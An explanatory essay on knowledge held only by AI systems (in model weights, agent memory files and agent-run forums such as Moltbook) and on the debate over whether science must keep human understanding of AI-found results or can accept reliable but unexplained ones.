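# Knowledge That Exists Only Inside AI Systems

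## What it means for knowledge to exist only inside AI systems

Machine-held knowledge is knowledge that AI systems hold and can use but that no human institution holds in a form its people understand. Human institutions, such as universities, journals, courts, regulators and professions, are how people keep, check and pass on what they know. Machine-held knowledge could arise in ordinary work. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory hands the planning of its enzyme tests to an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on its own. In its second week, the agent finds that running the tests in a certain order of temperatures halves the failures. It writes four lines about this in its notes file, which it rereads each morning, and follows that order for eight months. The staff see better enzymes and smaller bills, but nobody has a reason to open the file, so even the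 head of the laboratory could not explain why the failures dropped.

Most of the parts of this story already exist. *Kempner Researchers Create Social Network for “AI Scientists” to Collaborate* (John, 2026) describes ClawInstitute, a Harvard platform on which AI agents propose ideas, review one another's work and run computer experiments with a library of more than 1,000 tools. A timer called a heartbeat keeps the agents working around the clock without a person asking. When other agents find fault with a post, the agent that wrote it adjusts its way of working. As a result, each agent has "its own optimized skill", according to Shanghua Gao, who co-leads the project. In an early trial, the agents proposed mutations to improve a protein, and the researchers revealed the results of earlier laboratory experiments to them round by round, so people already had the data behind whatever the agents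 worked out about the protein. The adjusted skills are closer to the enzyme case, because a person would have to examine the agents to learn what those skills are. Ada Fang, the other co-leader, also says that agents left to converse without direction produce nothing useful, which is a reason not to assume that such platforms are full of lost discoveries.

Writers on machine-held knowledge disagree about whether it is a concern. Some hold that people must continue to understand what science finds. Others are satisfied if the results prove reliable, and still others worry mainly about who controls the knowledge. All of them need some account of where the knowledge is held and who can access it.

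### Unexpressed, unread and withheld knowledge

Unexpressed knowledge is knowledge that shows in an AI system's behavior but that neither the system nor anyone else has put into words or symbols people can read. Chess engines are the familiar example. Carter, in *The Legibility Problem* (2026), points out that the top engines often choose moves strong players cannot fully understand, and that players trust the engines anyway because they are plainly better at chess.

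Unread knowledge is knowledge that an AI system has written down but that no person has read and understood. The four lines in the laboratory's notes file are unread knowledge until somebody reads and understands them. That is easy to do for a single item, but Carter's main fear is that discoveries end up "effectively stranded" in more AI output than any institution can work through. He also expects research agents to develop concepts and conventions that suit other agents, in which case reading the file would not be enough to understand it.

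Something is not machine-held just because people do not fully understand it. Carter's example is metformin, a diabetes drug that patients have taken for more than 70 years although nobody fully knows how it works. People in medicine still understand a great deal about it, including the chemistry, animal studies and clinical trials that led to it. The case would be different if an AI system had picked the drug on evidence that no person had gone through.

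Withheld knowledge is knowledge that an AI developer has, or that only its systems have, and that the developer keeps from everyone else. It is a borderline case because the developer's staff may understand the finding, in which case people know it but outsiders have no source they can consult. It belongs in the discussion partly because outsiders cannot tell whether the staff understand a finding or merely have a system that uses it. Staff who work with internal models, which a developer uses but has not released, may also not know everything those models can do.

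### How weights store knowledge

A language model is a very long calculation, and its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The weights start out random and are set during training. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have improved the prediction, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. It repeats this over trillions of words. Each passage slightly changes a vast number of weights, which also carry changes from a vast number of other passages. The model acquires skills in the same way as facts. The program never writes a fact to a specific address, as a database would, so training produces no index of where each fact is stored.

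Researchers know roughly where facts tend to be stored. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, contain blocks called multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how these blocks recall facts. Patterns of activity inside the model stand for features, such as the name "Michael" or the name "Jordan". When both are strongly active, the block's weights respond to the combination and add what training has linked to it, such as basketball. One block can do this for several facts at once. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) offers a formula for building a fact-storing block directly, without training, and reports changing the facts a transformer recalled by swapping one block for another. Finding one particular fact in a model that someone else trained on most of the internet is still much harder.

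The usual early estimate of how much knowledge a language model can store comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented as many as 20 million people, gave each one a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and turned these details into short English biographies. Because the details were random, they could calculate how many bits (answers to yes-or-no questions) it takes to specify them all, then use a trained model's accuracy to work out the minimum number of bits it must be storing. This minimum was about 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of model shapes and sizes. Models without any MLP blocks came close to the same figure after enough training, so facts can be stored elsewhere, though they usually sit in those blocks.

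The capacity of 2 bits per parameter depends on repetition. Allen-Zhu and Li measured it when training presented each fact 1,000 times, and it fell to 1 bit with 100 presentations. When they mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, the capacity for useful facts at 100 presentations dropped by a factor of 20. A new discovery that appears in only a handful of documents is therefore a poor candidate for storage in weights as a plain fact. If weights hold things that people do not know, those things are more likely to be skills that training rewards repeatedly, such as a way of solving a class of problems, than isolated facts.

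Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, removed meaning from the test altogether. They trained models on random strings, in which there is no pattern to learn, so that any success at prediction has to come from storage. On their definition a model has memorized a string to the extent that having the model lets one write the string down in fewer bits. For a dataset X and a trained model M,

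memorization = H(X) − H(X | M)

where H(X) is the information in the data and H(X | M) is the information still missing once one has the model. As the dataset grew, this total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. With ordinary text the models also filled up, and past that point they kept less of individual passages and began to learn general patterns in their place.

Neither number holds for all models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter from a similar random-data test on very small transformers, the smallest of which stored under 5,000 bits. Morris and colleagues also took their average from small models, with about 80,000 to 7 million parameters, and the largest model in their whole study had 1.5 billion. Applying any of these figures to a model with a trillion parameters is an extrapolation.

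With that warning, the sum is short. At the older and lower of the two best-known estimates:

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 2 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 250,000,000,000 bytes

At 2 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model could store about 250 gigabytes of knowledge, which fits on an ordinary laptop. At 3.6 bits the total is 450 gigabytes, and at 0.8 bits it is 100. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain under 14 billion bits of knowledge, or less than 2 gigabytes. At 2 bits per parameter, the model would have room for more than 140 times that amount.

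Some evidence from full-sized models supports the link between size and stored facts, though it does not settle the number of bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 models with published weights, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 factual questions of rising obscurity. Accuracy climbed steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, and newer models recalled no more than older ones of the same size. Li's explanation is that better training can compress reasoning skill into fewer weights, but not arbitrary facts. For example, the year an institution opened takes about 9 bits to specify, even if it is known to fall within the last five centuries. At 2 bits per parameter, that is the capacity of four or five weights, although the fact is not stored in any particular four or five.

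All of these experiments measure storage capacity, using facts the experimenters already knew. Li describes the leading models as compressed images of what experts have published, which is probably right for most of their contents. The capacity experiments cannot measure how much of the rest is unexpressed knowledge, because their method requires a list of the facts beforehand.

### How agents keep notes

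Agent memory consists of notes, files or databases that an agent writes and later reads back while its weights stay the same. It is much easier to follow than training because most of it is plain text. A well-documented case is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that appeared in November 2025 and manages files, email and other applications for its owner. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined the full set-up of one OpenClaw agent, Corvus, running the February 2026 version. A major release since then may have changed some details.

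The agent starts a cycle every 30 minutes to four hours. Each time, the software assembles the language model's context window, the text the model will see: general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, files about the agent and its owner, and some recent history. For Corvus, this came to about 25,300 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) before anything new arrived. The model then works, and the software deletes the working text at the end of the cycle.

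An observation therefore outlasts the cycle only if the agent chooses to write it to that day's file. During consolidation, the notes worth keeping go into a long-term file called MEMORY.md. When the agent next wakes, the software retrieves them by loading MEMORY.md and the agent's other standing files into the context window. It trims any file longer than 20,000 characters and limits the total to 150,000.

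An agent can forget a note because the agent or its owner deletes it, as in any document. The trimming can also drop a note from the agent's view while leaving it on the disk, and Dube and colleagues stress that the note then has no effect on what the agent does. If the enzyme agent's four lines had fallen past the limit, the agent would have stopped using the method, even though anyone who opened the file could still have read it.

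The agent also loses most of what it reads elsewhere. Dube and colleagues describe a system that does not automatically save other agents' posts, a limitation they call "goldfish-horizon cognition". They attribute this to the memory design, not the language model, and suggest that agents with lasting memory of what they read might really learn from one another. Nobody had tested this on OpenClaw when they wrote.

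### Archives that machines write for machines

A machine-only archive is a shared store that AI systems write and read and that people seldom or never consult. Research records designed for machine readers are one possible kind. The examples researchers have studied most are social networks that people can view freely. These are machine-only only to the extent that hardly anyone reads them through.

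Of the two best-known examples, Agent4Science is closer to actual research. The University of Chicago Data Science Institute describes it as a social network for science whose participants are AI agents. Chenhao Tan and his team built it so that agents could share papers, write detailed peer reviews and debate them. People give each agent a personality and a field, then observe. Claw Times, citing a count from *Nature*, reported roughly 40,000 comments from more than 150 agents. People can read the papers too, so if unread knowledge is forming there, it is in the reviews and debates.

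Moltbook is far larger and much less scholarly. It is a discussion site modelled on Reddit that opened to AI agents in January 2026. Its homepage, reproduced in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), includes the line "Humans welcome to observe." Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. Dube and colleagues took a smaller sample from the 100 largest communities over the site's first 23 days, which contained 361,605 posts averaging about 142 tokens. A person reading at 250 words a minute for forty hours a week would need well over a year to read those posts, not counting the 2.8 million comments.

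Such a person would not have learned much. Dube and colleagues classed 62% of the comments as low in substance, counting greetings, promotion, stock agreement and comments with no identifiable topic. Nearly 95% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that votes carry little information, that agents rarely argue and that information seldom leaves the site. It is also unclear how much of the material comes from agents acting alone. N. Li's *The Moltbook Illusion*, which Dube and colleagues cite, found that 54.8% of the agents showed signs of human influence and that four accounts produced 32% of all comments.

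Moltbook is weak evidence that AI systems are accumulating their own knowledge, but better evidence of how they could. Individual agents retain almost nothing from the site, yet they keep reading and rewriting a shared stream, which Dube and colleagues compare to "a distributed external memory". Wording and ideas can therefore persist on the site even when no single agent remembers them. Carter calls Moltbook closer to AI slop than to AI science, but worries about the same dynamic once the agents are good at research.

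### Who can read, copy, search and erase each store

| Store | Read | Copy | Search | Erase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nobody can read them as text; people with access can question the model | Anyone who has the file, but only as a whole | By asking, with no assurance that the answer is true or complete | The developer can delete its copy of the file; removing a single item is unreliable |
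| Agent memory | The agent, and whoever controls the machine or account | The same people, one file or line at a time | Ordinary text search, if the notes are in ordinary language | The agent or its owner, quickly, though backups may survive |
| Machine-only archive | Anyone on an open site; on a closed one, those the operator admits | Anyone who can download it | Text search finds words but not which posts deserve attention | The operator, except for copies that others have made |

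Anyone who searches a model's weights by asking it questions needs an independent way to check the answers. Li and some colleagues have a long-running private test in which they ask each new model what it knows about the Hackergame, a computer security contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o knew that the contest existed but made up the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones. Li could tell the real challenges from the invented ones only because the organisers publish the official list. No such list exists for knowledge that is truly machine-held. Methods for reading the weights directly might help, but they have their own difficulties.

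Knowledge is hard to erase from an AI model. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data from a model while leaving the rest intact, and developers want it for copyrighted, private or dangerous material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) surveys the work on language models, reports that studies repeatedly find the techniques fragile, and examines how further training can bring back what a model had supposedly lost. The techniques are probably fragile partly because each fact is spread over many weights, which makes it hard to isolate one piece of knowledge for study or to be sure that it is gone.

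Archives depend most on their operator. In February 2026 the security firm Wiz found a key in Moltbook's public code that gave anyone full power to read and alter the site's database. Moltbook fixed the flaw within hours. Readers might notice changes to old entries on a site that people read closely, but probably not on one whose only regular readers are agents that forget what they read.

### Whether this counts as knowledge

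A long tradition in philosophy treats knowledge as true belief that the believer has good reason to hold, so knowledge requires a believer. On that account, if AI systems have no beliefs and no person has read the notes file, the laboratory has an improved process but nobody knows why it is better.

Karl Popper argued in "Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject" (1968) that knowledge can exist without anyone knowing it. He distinguished subjective knowledge, which is a state of somebody's mind, from objective knowledge, which consists of problems, theories and arguments and exists whether or not anybody has them in mind. One of his examples is a set of logarithm tables that a computer calculates and prints. Libraries take the volumes, but years go by before anyone consults them, and no human being will ever look at many of the figures. Popper held that each figure is still objective knowledge.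 To the objection that a book without a reader is only paper with black spots on it, he answered that a bird's nest is a nest even if no bird ever lives in it. In the same way, something is a book because somebody could understand it, even if nobody ever opens it.

This is a strong argument for taking unread knowledge seriously as knowledge. It proves less about AI systems than it may seem to, because people understood logarithms thoroughly before the computer printed any, knew what each figure meant, and could recalculate any they doubted. The tables also stood in libraries whose readers knew how to use them, so they would not count as machine-held. The same figures would count if they were kept in a store that only agents consult, in a notation no person has learned. Whether they met Popper's condition would then depend on whether someone could still decipher them in practice. Meeting the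 condition would not show that the figures were correct. The tables were right because a sound procedure had produced them, and a confidently worded note in an agent's memory file, or a comment on Moltbook, has no such backing.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, is the better guide to unexpressed knowledge. He observed that people know more than they can tell. For example, people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can rarely say how they do it. Georgescu and Narayanamurti's *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?* shows how much of science rests on what philosophers call tacit knowledge, such as which methods are likely to work, what to ignore, and whom to ask when an instrument malfunctions. One scientist told the sociologist Harry Collins that a published article always contains enough to show that its authors did the work, but never enough to let anyone else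 do it. If a technician's feel for an instrument counts as knowledge, then being unable to put something into words can't disqualify an AI system from knowing it.

The comparison has limits. Apprentices learn a technician's skill by working alongside her, in a community that would notice if the skill failed. Georgescu and Narayanamurti think this dependence on people makes tacit knowledge fragile, since part of it is lost when the technician retires. A model's skill can be copied to another model as a file, without any person having to learn it.

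Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, takes Polanyi much further. He argues that if human-readable rules could describe everything a language model does, those rules would be equivalent to an expert system, the kind of program that engineers of the 1980s built by interviewing specialists and writing down their rules. Because expert systems turned out much weaker than language models, he concludes that the part of a model's ability that exceeds an expert system is exactly the part that no readable rules can capture. But the failure of expert systems shows only that specialists and engineers could not write down the necessary rules with the methods they had. A readable description may still exist, and people with better tools and a working model to examine might find large parts of it. Cheng grants that partial explanations of what happens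 inside models have scientific value.

Georgescu and Narayanamurti divide tacit knowledge in a more useful way. Some of it could be written down but nobody has bothered, like the reason for a design choice or the list of things that did not work. Some of it may be impossible to put into words, though scholars have not settled this. Machine-held knowledge probably divides the same way. If an agent has an unexplained habit of testing at low temperatures first, it might be able to explain the habit if asked, or the habit may be the product of a billion small adjustments with no short description. Nobody can tell which from the behaviour alone.

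## The view that people must go on understanding what science finds

The enzyme laboratory gets better results from a method that none of its staff can explain. The most careful case for objecting to this, even when the method works, comes from Heidari and Mohseni (2026), a computer scientist and a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, they assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science, so that their argument will still hold when newer models fix the faults of current ones. They assume only that AI is more competent, and their argument works whether or not it shares human values.

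Heidari and Mohseni begin with an imaginary oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains its answers. It might supply a vaccine against a new virus, and they think people should use the vaccine. But nobody in that world could explain why it worked, and nobody could carry on if the oracle went away.

### Durable collective human understanding

Heidari and Mohseni's principle is that science cannot give up its aim of "durable, collective human understanding of the world". People seek that understanding for the sake of their own ends and values. Science also aims to predict things and cure diseases, but Heidari and Mohseni hold that success at those aims cannot replace the understanding.

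People can know something because they were told it, but to understand it they have to grasp the reasons themselves. Someone can know that a bridge is safe because an engineer told her, without understanding why it is safe. An archive of correct AI findings that nobody can explain would therefore do nothing for science's aim of understanding, however useful it was.

Heidari and Mohseni divide understanding into three abilities. Comprehension is the ability to explain a claim, including its assumptions, methods and limits. Critical assessment is the ability to challenge the claim and, if necessary, reject it. Capability retention is a community's ability to keep doing the work without depending entirely on a particular AI system. They expect that people will often still comprehend AI results, but that heavy reliance on AI will more readily weaken critical assessment and capability retention.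 For example, a research group might follow an AI-written analysis even though none of its members would have caught a mistake in it.

"Collective" means that no single scientist has to understand everything, as long as the human members of the community understand it between them. "Durable" means that each generation of researchers trains the next, rather than only storing the results.

They give three reasons why people should go on understanding what science finds. The intrinsic reason is that understanding is an achievement worth having for its own sake. The instrumental reason is that people who understand something can anticipate, diagnose and correct its failures, including the failures of AI systems. The third reason is collective self-determination, because a society governs itself only if it can decide together what to pursue, and people cannot contest or correct what they do not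 understand.

The instrumental rationale is the one most likely to persuade a sceptic, but it is harder to defend if AI is assumed to be better at science than people, because human checks may then seem to add little. Heidari and Mohseni answer that an AI system's past accuracy does not guarantee accuracy in a new domain, and that confirming it there requires a check that does not rely wholly on that system.

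*The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) gives a reason why people can help check AI research even if they are weaker checkers than the AI. The AI agents that propose the hypotheses, design the experiments and validate the results may all share one underlying model and its blind spots. If they do, a second run repeats the first run's error, and if the flawed result enters the training data, later models start from it. People make different mistakes, so they may catch errors that the model would repeat.

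Jeannot, a computer scientist at the French research institute Inria, also describes how a field could lose the people who can check an AI's work without anyone deciding that it should. If an AI system does in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, universities have a reason to hire fewer students. He predicts that output would rise at first, but that later too few people would have the expertise to evaluate or correct the AI. He supports this forecast with a parallel to the loss of craft skills in the industrial revolution.

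Heidari and Mohseni accept that the instrumental rationale would matter less if developers solved alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people want, and could prove they had. They think the other two rationales would matter just as much as before.

### A test for handing work to AI

They derive a two-part test from the principle. Under "human understanding", researchers may hand a task to AI only if their field can still understand, defend and dispute the resulting claims itself, and will keep the skills to do so. Under "human direction", accountable people must keep judging which questions matter and what findings mean for human ends. The public institutions and communities that research affects should set its goals and uses, while researchers are responsible for hypotheses, methods and interpretations.

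The direction requirement would apply even to an AI with perfect knowledge of what people value. Heidari and Mohseni compare this case to an election. If an AI could predict the winner with certainty, announcing the prediction would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. They would welcome an AI that proposed research agendas, as long as people set the standards for judging its proposals and had real power to reject them. AI can make routine choices on the same terms.

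How much of a research task people can hand over to AI depends on which part of it produces the understanding. In a systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a question, understanding comes mostly from putting the studies together, so AI can do the searching and screening. In ethnography, the researcher's relationship with the people she studies is the method, so an AI that took her place would be doing different research. Trainees are a special case in every kind of research, and Heidari and Mohseni want them to practise the core skills without AI until they are competent.

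Nobody can see whether a researcher thought a question through before asking an AI about it. The two authors therefore put less weight on policing AI use than on whether researchers can defend their work without AI, in examinations, job talks and replies to reviewers. That standard can fairly be applied to their own paper because, by Heidari's account, the wording of both its central definition and its two-part test originated in suggestions from Claude, Anthropic's model.

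### Verified findings and understood findings

A verified finding is a claim that has passed checks the community accepts, such as replication or a computer check of a proof. An understood finding is a verified finding that members of a human community can also explain, defend and contest. AI can increase the number of verified findings much faster than the number of understood ones, as it already has in mathematics.

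Suppose a field produces 1,000 verified findings a year and its members come to understand 900 of them. AI then raises the total to 10,000, and people, working harder and with better tools, come to understand 1,500. The understood share has fallen from 90% to 15%, although people understand more findings than before. Heidari and Mohseni rightly treat the gap between verified and understood findings as one indicator of a field's dependence on AI, since a wide gap does not by itself mean that people have become more ignorant.

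Supporters of this view propose four rules for managing the gap between what AI systems find and what people understand. First, a paper reporting an AI-found result must state whether any human can explain why the result holds. Second, anyone whose argument relies on a finding nobody understands must say so. Third, funders should pay for the work of explaining verified findings, and universities should credit it, as research in its own right. Fourth, that work should start where a mistake would do serious or lasting damage, where a lot of other research rests on the result, or where the result affects which goals society chooses.

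Medicine already has a version of the labelling rule. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2017) requires a drug's label to include a statement about the lack of information if nobody knows how the drug works. A parallel rule for older drugs, in the Code's *Specific requirements on content and format of labeling*, was still in force in June 2026. Zittrain (2022), in *Intellectual Debt*, found such a statement on the leaflet for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake.

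Zittrain, a law professor, calls it "intellectual debt" when a society accepts answers and leaves the explanations for later. Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, and he dates an explanation of how it works to 1995. Labels alone evidently do not get such answers explained, which is a good argument for also funding the work of explaining them and deciding which to explain first. Zittrain wants a "balance sheet" that records where people have used unexplained answers in other systems. This is close to Heidari and Mohseni's dependence rule, and probably the hardest part to carry out, because a researcher may not know that a result she relies on depends on an unexplained one three papers back.

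### A drug that nobody can explain

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose an AI system picks out a molecule for heart failure. In a trial of 2,000 patients, 120 of the 1,000 on standard treatment die within a year, compared with 80 of the 1,000 who also take the new drug. A second trial has the same result. Nobody knows what the molecule does in the body, and the system's reasons for choosing it are in a log that no one has read.

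Cardiologists know how trials work and can question the data, so they can explain and defend the claim that the drug saves lives. The finding has been verified, but they do not understand why the drug saves lives.

Using AI to search for the molecule passes the test if a named researcher decided to pursue the molecule for reasons she can state, such as good results in animals, and if the field still has chemists who could run and judge a search themselves. The company would fail the test if it had also let the system decide what the trial results meant and whom to treat, and nobody could defend those conclusions.

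Doctors can prescribe the drug in the meantime, but the paper announcing it carries the label. If another team argues that a related molecule should help kidney patients, the team must disclose that its argument rests on an unexplained result. Research into how the drug works gets high priority, because many thousands of people will take it for years and could be harmed by an effect discovered late. If that research showed that the molecule also blocks a protein the liver needs, doctors would know which patients to watch before anyone fell ill.

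None of this requires an exception to the rules. Heidari and Mohseni allow one only when the research itself should skip the work of understanding, for example by leaving both investigation and interpretation wholly to AI because a faster result would save many lives. They attach four conditions: the stakes must be exceptional; the people affected, or their legitimate representatives, must decide democratically; the researchers must disclose that they have set understanding aside; and the results must get priority for later explanation. The requirement that humans direct the research still applies.

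Real cases have so far been less troubling than the invented one. Nature (2026) reported on researchers who used a neural network to screen 6.1 million molecules for activity against gonorrhoea. One candidate, which they found after retraining the network, killed drug-resistant strains in the laboratory. Further experiments showed that it inhibits an enzyme the bacterium needs to build its cell wall. The researchers could learn this by studying the molecule, whether or not anyone could explain why the network had picked it. Scientists can sometimes understand what an AI has found even when the AI itself remains opaque.

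### Carter's translation layer

Carter has a similar concern for a more practical reason. A discovery is useful only once it becomes a therapy, a material or a policy, so laboratories, clinics and regulators have to be able to work with it. He fears that discoveries will remain stuck in unreadable output, and the waste worries him as much as the ignorance. He also accepts that real breakthroughs may require some loss of legibility. Scientific revolutions have always replaced old concepts with new ones, usually over generations, and AI might do it in months.

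He doubts that partnership between people and AI will last. In a 2005 chess tournament, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat both grandmasters and supercomputers. By 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero was so strong that a human partner added nothing. If the same happens in science, keeping people involved will slow it down. Heidari and Mohseni are willing to accept that delay, while Carter would rather avoid it.

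He wants to build a "translation layer" between human and AI science rather than slow AI research. It would include public repositories where people can question AI findings, AI systems designed to explain discoveries rather than make them, and tools for tracking how communities of AI scientists change their concepts.

The proposal is sensible, but it leaves open how much the layer has to translate. Carter writes that discoveries people cannot interpret cannot be deployed, yet his example of metformin shows that medicine can use a drug without a full explanation. Doctors need to know what dose to give, which patients to treat and what the risks are. A translation layer that supplied only this information would make stranded discoveries usable, but people would still not fully understand them.

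A fuller explanation also has to be checked. Jeannot warns that people may come to need AI to explain theories as well as generate them, and a fluent explanation can be wrong. One of the readers who replied to Carter at Asimov Press observed that a chess engine's ability is proved by its wins, while an AI with a theory beyond human understanding may have no way to prove anything. Another answered that checking a result is often much easier than finding it. The second reader is right about a drug, which can succeed or fail in a trial, but the first may be right about a theory of consciousness. Where experiments are possible, a reasonable way to check an explanation is to see whether researchers who have read it can correctly predict something new.

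### Lives lost to delay

Suppose that leaving a research programme entirely to AI would produce a cure two years sooner, and that the disease kills 50,000 people a year. Insisting on human-led research would then lead to 100,000 more deaths, and the intrinsic value of understanding seems small in comparison. Heidari and Mohseni offer four replies to this objection, which is harder to answer than the ones they face about whether depending on AI is really new.

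They say that their rules govern what enters the scientific record as understood, and leave society free to use treatments that nobody can explain. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and they still use lithium that way. *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* notes that the FDA does not require a known mechanism. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA between 2013 and 2023* counts 49 drugs with unclear mechanisms among 583 that the FDA approved, or about one in twelve. So nobody has to die waiting for an explanation of a drug that already works. But this reply does not address the two-year delay in the example, which occurs during the research, while people choose hypotheses and work out what results mean.

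Their next reply is that using what nobody understands can itself do harm, because people become less able to foresee and correct the consequences. Zittrain agrees that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because it was unexplained, but he points out that possible interactions multiply as unexplained drugs accumulate, and that doctors often discover the bad ones only after the drugs are on sale. Among 49 drugs there are 1,176 possible pairs. Knowing how a drug works also helps developers spot toxicity, and sometimes lets them shorten or skip the middle phase of human trials. These benefits are real, but neither Zittrain nor Heidari and Mohseni estimate how many lives they would save, so the reply shows only that lives are at stake whether or not people use what they don't understand.

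Heidari and Mohseni also argue that, in the extreme, human survival may depend on keeping the ability to rebuild, revise or replace the systems people rely on. This is a strong reason to keep skilled researchers in every important field, but a weak reason to have them lead every project, since a society could train and keep such researchers while AI ran most drug research alone.

The remaining reply is the exception for urgent need, which concedes the point for emergencies. It would suit a pandemic but fits badly with a disease that kills 50,000 people every year for decades. Few governments would call such a disease an emergency, even though it kills more people than most emergencies do. Heidari and Mohseni do not say how high the stakes must be. If cancer and heart disease qualify, a large part of medical research could fall under the exception. If they do not, the exception would not prevent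 the 100,000 deaths in the example.

So the replies answer the objection for treatments that already exist and for acute crises, but not for the slow, ordinary research in between. Heidari and Mohseni admit part of this, namely that explaining results that already work takes money away from finding new ones. They think their three rationales justify the expense.

AI may affect how much it costs to understand a discovery. *Researchers discover new antibiotic for IBD* (Dillon, 2025) describes how Jon Stokes's laboratory at McMaster University worked out the mechanism of enterololin, an antibiotic for inflammatory bowel disease. The laboratory had found the drug by high-throughput screening, according to MIT's *AI maps how a new antibiotic targets gut bacteria*, and used AI to explain how it works. In 100 seconds, the AI model DiffDock predicted that the drug attacks LolCDE, a group of proteins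 that certain bacteria need to survive. Months of conventional laboratory work confirmed the prediction. Stokes estimated that the whole study took six months and cost $60,000, compared with up to two years and about $2 million for a thorough conventional study.

Studying all 49 of the FDA's unexplained drugs would cost $98 million at the usual price and about $3 million at the enterololin price. Both figures are probably too low, because drugs that reach the market unexplained, like metformin, tend to be the harder ones to explain. Cheaper explanations would not reduce the time people take to choose questions and judge answers, but they would remove much of the conflict over money, provided that AI gets better at helping people explain discoveries about as fast as it gets better at making them.

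## The view that reliable results are enough

The staff of the enzyme laboratory could reasonably be content, since their method has worked for eight months and saves them money. Anyone who thinks that reliable results are enough would want to know whether somebody had tested the method properly, but would ask why it works only when an answer seemed likely to be useful. People who hold this view can still value understanding, but they don't think a result has to wait for it.

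### Trusting people and trusting systems

The philosophical case is older than modern AI. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) listed things he believed without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He thought he might never be able to follow the evidence for relativity, since he had been unable to master freshman calculus. This reliance on evidence that only other people have is called epistemic dependence. Hardwig argued that such beliefs can be rational if the believer has good reason to think that an expert has done the necessary work. A layperson who insisted on checking everything herself would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

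Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig described a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building the equipment and collecting the data each took about 50 person-years. The team then searched more than two million photographs to find 47 events of the kind it wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the results had required it. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the real knower is the community.

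In *AI and the expert*, Ross (2022) proposes basing our use of opaque AI (AI whose inner workings people cannot follow) on the layperson's relationship with experts. Heidari and Mohseni reject the comparison. When a patient relies on a cardiologist, the person who has the understanding is someone others can question, contradict and hold to account. If no one can explain an AI result, there is no such person. Hardwig's own argument supports them, because he held that a chain of appeals to authority is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. Koskinen (2023) raises a similar problem in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*. Collaborative science depends on trust between people who can answer for their work and their tools, and she argues that essentially opaque AI leaves no one able to do so.

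The best recent defence of relying on such systems is Ortmann's *Of Opaque Oracles* (2025). He answers Koskinen with the example of AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Biologists use its predictions although nobody understands everything the network learned in training. Ortmann argues that "trust is not necessary, but reliability is" for relying on an opaque system. He wants compelling empirical evidence that the system is reliable in the context where people use it, and trustworthy researchers who have tested it adequately. On this account the chain of authority does end with people, but they have evidence about the system's record, not knowledge of the reasons behind each prediction.

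In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Peters (2024) adds that people often take responsibility for things they do not fully understand. Parents are usually liable for the damage their three-year-old does, even if they have no idea why the child did it. Scientists do not fully understand their own minds either, and the reasons they give may be rationalisations. He thinks scientists' claims deserve trust because of outside checks, such as methodological training, reporting guidelines and attempts to reproduce results. He concedes that the equivalent checks on AI may not yet be as thorough.

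Ortmann and Peters are right about systems like AlphaFold2, because researchers can compare its predictions with shapes measured in the laboratory. The case for requiring a person who can be questioned is much stronger when an AI produces a single novel result, since a track record requires a series of similar problems with known answers. Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) makes the point about mathematics, where an answer is fragile if nobody can survey the steps that led to it, and "somebody very skilled needs to check". A computer can now do that checking for a formal proof, but not for a theory of how cancers spread.

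Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that a doctor who relies on a reliable but opaque AI does not know that what it tells him is true, because his belief could easily be false. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, defends the opposing claim that a good record can justify trust in an AI nobody can explain. In a hypothetical example, an AI that is right 98% of the time misdiagnoses 20 patients in 1,000, and the doctor cannot tell which 20. If the doctor alone is right 95% of the time, he misdiagnoses 50. Patients should prefer the AI, though they would do better with a doctor who understood enough to catch some of its mistakes without overruling it when it was right.

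### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Doctors have long used treatments without being able to explain how they work, such as general anaesthesia and metformin, and it would have been cruel to make patients wait for the explanations. Supporters of this view argue that if society accepts unexplained results from a drug, it should accept them from an AI.

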